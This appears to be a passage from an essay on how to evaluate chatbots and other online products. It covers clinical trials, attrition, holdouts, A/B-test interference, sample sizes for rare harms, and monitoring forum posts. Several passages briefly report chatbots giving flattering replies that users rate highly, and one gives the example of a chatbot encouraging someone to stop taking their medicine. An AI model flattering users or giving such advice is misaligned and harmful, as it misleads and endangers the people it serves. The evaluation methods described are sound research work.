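Other trials have found that chatbots help their users. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 2,069 people at two Chinese hospitals. A randomly chosen group talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, and the chatbot sent the specialist a report. Their consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average, compared with 4.41 for patients who didn't use the chatbot. They rated communication with the doctor at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 among the other patients.

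The chatbot had been designed with patients and hospital staff, and it asked patients for their history instead of relying on them to ask the right question. This may be why it did better than the general-purpose models in Bean and colleagues' study, although the tasks were very different. Shorter consultations help a crowded hospital but not necessarily the patients, who had also spent 3.5 minutes with the chatbot. Patients knew whether they had used it, which may have influenced their ratings. The main outcomes did not include patients' health.

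*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues at Google, 2026) compared two ways of instructing the same model. One version led people through a structured preparation for a doctor's appointment, and the other only answered health questions. 73.8 per cent of people felt prepared after using the structured version, compared with 57.0 per cent after using the other. Doctors who didn't know which version they were reading judged the preparation comprehensive 67.2 per cent of the time for the structured version and 50.6 per cent for the other.

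The doctors' ratings of the conversations were not significantly correlated with how prepared the patients felt, so a team that collected only one kind of rating couldn't infer the other. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it shows that structure helps but not that people are better off using the chatbot than not using one.

### Following people, including those who leave

A rating at the end of a conversation can't show what someone does next. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes and afterwards reported following its advice about health, careers and relationships. If people act on advice, a team needs to ask them later how it turned out.

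The people who remain to answer a trial's questions may not be typical of everyone who started it. Google's trial randomised 5,960 people, but only 802 had a conversation that was included in the analysis. Tan and colleagues excluded conversations that were empty, off the subject or started in the wrong part of the app, among others. They kept 46 per cent of conversations with the structured version and 37 per cent with the simpler one. If people who disliked a version gave up before asking a health question, the results leave them out. The safest analysis counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the product. A survey of those who stopped can help explain why they did.

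Results for subgroups need similar care. In the Chinese trial, consultations became shorter in every group examined, but people with high incomes did not find their doctors significantly more attentive. If a group makes up 5 per cent of users, a trial needs 20 times as many people to measure that group's result as precisely as it would otherwise measure the result for all users.

Holdouts extend the follow-up to months or years. A company might keep a random 1 per cent of users on January's version until December and then compare them with everyone else. This reveals the combined effect of losses too small to notice in any single test, such as a long run of slight slowdowns. However, engineers have to maintain the old version, and the people on it miss improvements. A holdout shows only the outcomes that the company measures, so the company should use surveys or tests to measure what users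 have learned, as well as counting their visits.

A team can test its metrics by deliberately making a change that everyone agrees is bad and checking whether each metric falls. When Microsoft's researchers gave people worse search results, for example, the number of different queries per session rose, so a higher count could not be a sign of success. For chatbots, flattering replies can serve as the worse version. People rated such replies more highly in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, so user ratings fail the check. A team can run these tests briefly, on volunteers and with harmless defects, but a metric that detects a slow page may still miss bad medical advice.

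### When one group affects the other

An A/B test assumes that what happens to one group doesn't affect the other. This often isn't true, and the effect is called interference.

Amazon's search engine learns from clicks and purchases which products people want. Musgrave, Han and Gupta (2023), in *Measuring Service-Level Learning Effects in Search Via Query-Randomized Experiments*, tested a change that showed people more new products so that the system could learn which ones were good. When they randomised users, the change seemed to have no effect, with purchases differing by −0.02 per cent. The control group had also benefited, because once people in the test group had clicked on a good new product, the system ranked it higher for everybody.

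The researchers then randomised search queries. They assigned each query to either the new method or the old one, so everyone who typed the same phrase got the same method. Most of what the system learned from one group of queries therefore stayed within that group. Purchases rose by 0.66 per cent. This design can't measure how a search affects what the same person does in later searches. It also produces noisier results, since a few popular queries account for much of the traffic.

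Interference can also make a change look better than it is. Suppose an advertiser always spends £1,000 a day, and half of users see a new ad format that attracts twice as much spending as the old one. The new format takes £667 and the old one £333, so the test shows a gain of 100 per cent. When everyone gets the new format, the advertiser still spends £1,000. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) describes a similar pattern at LinkedIn, where the difference between the groups shrank as more people got the new version. To remedy this, LinkedIn split the advertising budget between the two groups, but its system could run only one such experiment at a time.

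On a social app, people affect their friends, so a company can randomise whole schools or towns. The Kenyan trial randomised clinicians for a similar reason: a clinician who used the AI for some patients might have treated the others differently too. The drawback is that people in the same group tend to resemble one another, so each extra person adds less information. If each group has m people and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the trial needs this many times as many participants:

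1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 schools of 100 pupils and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 5.95. The 10,000 pupils provide about as much information as 1,700 people randomised individually.

### Harms too rare for a trial

If a harm affects a fraction p of users, the chance that a test with n users includes no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case, the test needs about 3/p users, which reduces the chance of including none to 0.05. For a harm that affects 1 user in 1,000, the test needs about 3,000 users. A test with 600 would more likely than not include no case.

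Seeing a case doesn't show that the product caused it. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 would have a mental health crisis during the trial anyway, and a chatbot raises this to 2 in 1,000. A trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. In the Kenyan trial, 17 patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group died or went to hospital. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

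A test can also find no harm even when the product would harm many people. If none of 3,000 users is harmed, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would be 100,000 people for a product with 100 million users.

Teams therefore have to keep checking for harm after launch. They can release an update gradually, with pauses long enough for problems to appear, and study people at high risk, among whom the harm is more common. They can also investigate individual cases. A transcript in which a chatbot encourages someone to stop taking their medicine is evidence that the chatbot contributed to what followed, although it doesn't show how often this happens.

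### Who can stop a launch?

Testers and users are the most likely to notice an unexpected problem, but companies can easily overrule their evidence, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update. Users of Anthropic's programming assistant began reporting problems in early March 2026. Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints at first, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. It later credited the discovery to users who had sent in reports or posted specific, reproducible examples.

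A workable rule lets a tester with a specific concern stop a launch until someone has designed and run a test for it. If a tester thinks the chatbot agrees too readily, the team might give it 200 descriptions of quarrels in which the user was at fault and count how often it sides with the user. The team then has a measurement, not just an impression, before the public gets the update. Some concerns will be mistaken, and testing them will delay the launch by a few days. If testers needed statistical proof before they could object, they would rarely stop a launch, because the company wouldn't yet have collected the necessary data.

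### Evidence from outside the company

Outsiders can test a product without its maker's help, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did with ChatGPT Health and Milli and colleagues did with Twitter's feed. Such audits show what a product gives people but seldom what happens to them afterwards. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms.

Public posts are another source of evidence. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025 on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Software sorted the posts into themes it found in the text. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about feeling attached to it both began to rise around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024.

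The researchers then asked how early someone could have noticed. They designed a monitoring system that checks new posts each day, using only what was available by then, and raises an alert when a theme becomes clearly more common than before. It also limits the risk of false alarms from checking every day. When they ran it on the old posts, it raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the issue.

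This is easier in hindsight, because Dai and colleagues already knew that therapy was a theme worth watching. The system raised no alert when it used the themes the software had learned by March 2023. The rise is also not evidence of harm. A fifth of the posts about therapy alone told a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact. People who post on Reddit are also not typical users, and they post about what seems new or moves them strongly.

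Forum posts can show that a small share of messages matters a great deal to the people who send them, which usage figures can miss. A study that Dai and colleagues cite put companionship and social or emotional issues at 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages. But in the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, at least 30 per cent of the forum's complaints about the change involved emotional support or attachment.

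### What limits these tests

Researchers can't knowingly expose people to serious harm, so they often study the people least likely to suffer it. Google's trial excluded pregnant women and people with known mental health disorders. Bean and colleagues used invented illnesses for safety. Both choices are reasonable, but they leave the greatest risks untested. A/B tests raise a different problem because most users don't know they are in one.

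A large technology company can afford to run a basic test of the whole product before a launch. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, and collected their data in under eight weeks, though they also needed seven doctors and a team of researchers. Trials of rare or slow harms cost far more.

Slow outcomes are harder to measure because companies replace their products so quickly. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time GPT-4o was no longer ChatGPT's default model. A company that tests its own product doesn't have to wait for publication, but it still can't learn in two weeks how people will be doing in a year.

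Companies also control most of the data. Only they can keep a holdout group, contact people who have left or compare what millions of users did next. They can choose which results to publish, and outsiders can't easily check the results. Google's researchers tested Google's own product, although they registered the trial and had independent doctors rate the conversations. Even the academics who controlled the analysis in the experiments on leaving Facebook and Instagram needed Meta to agree to take part.
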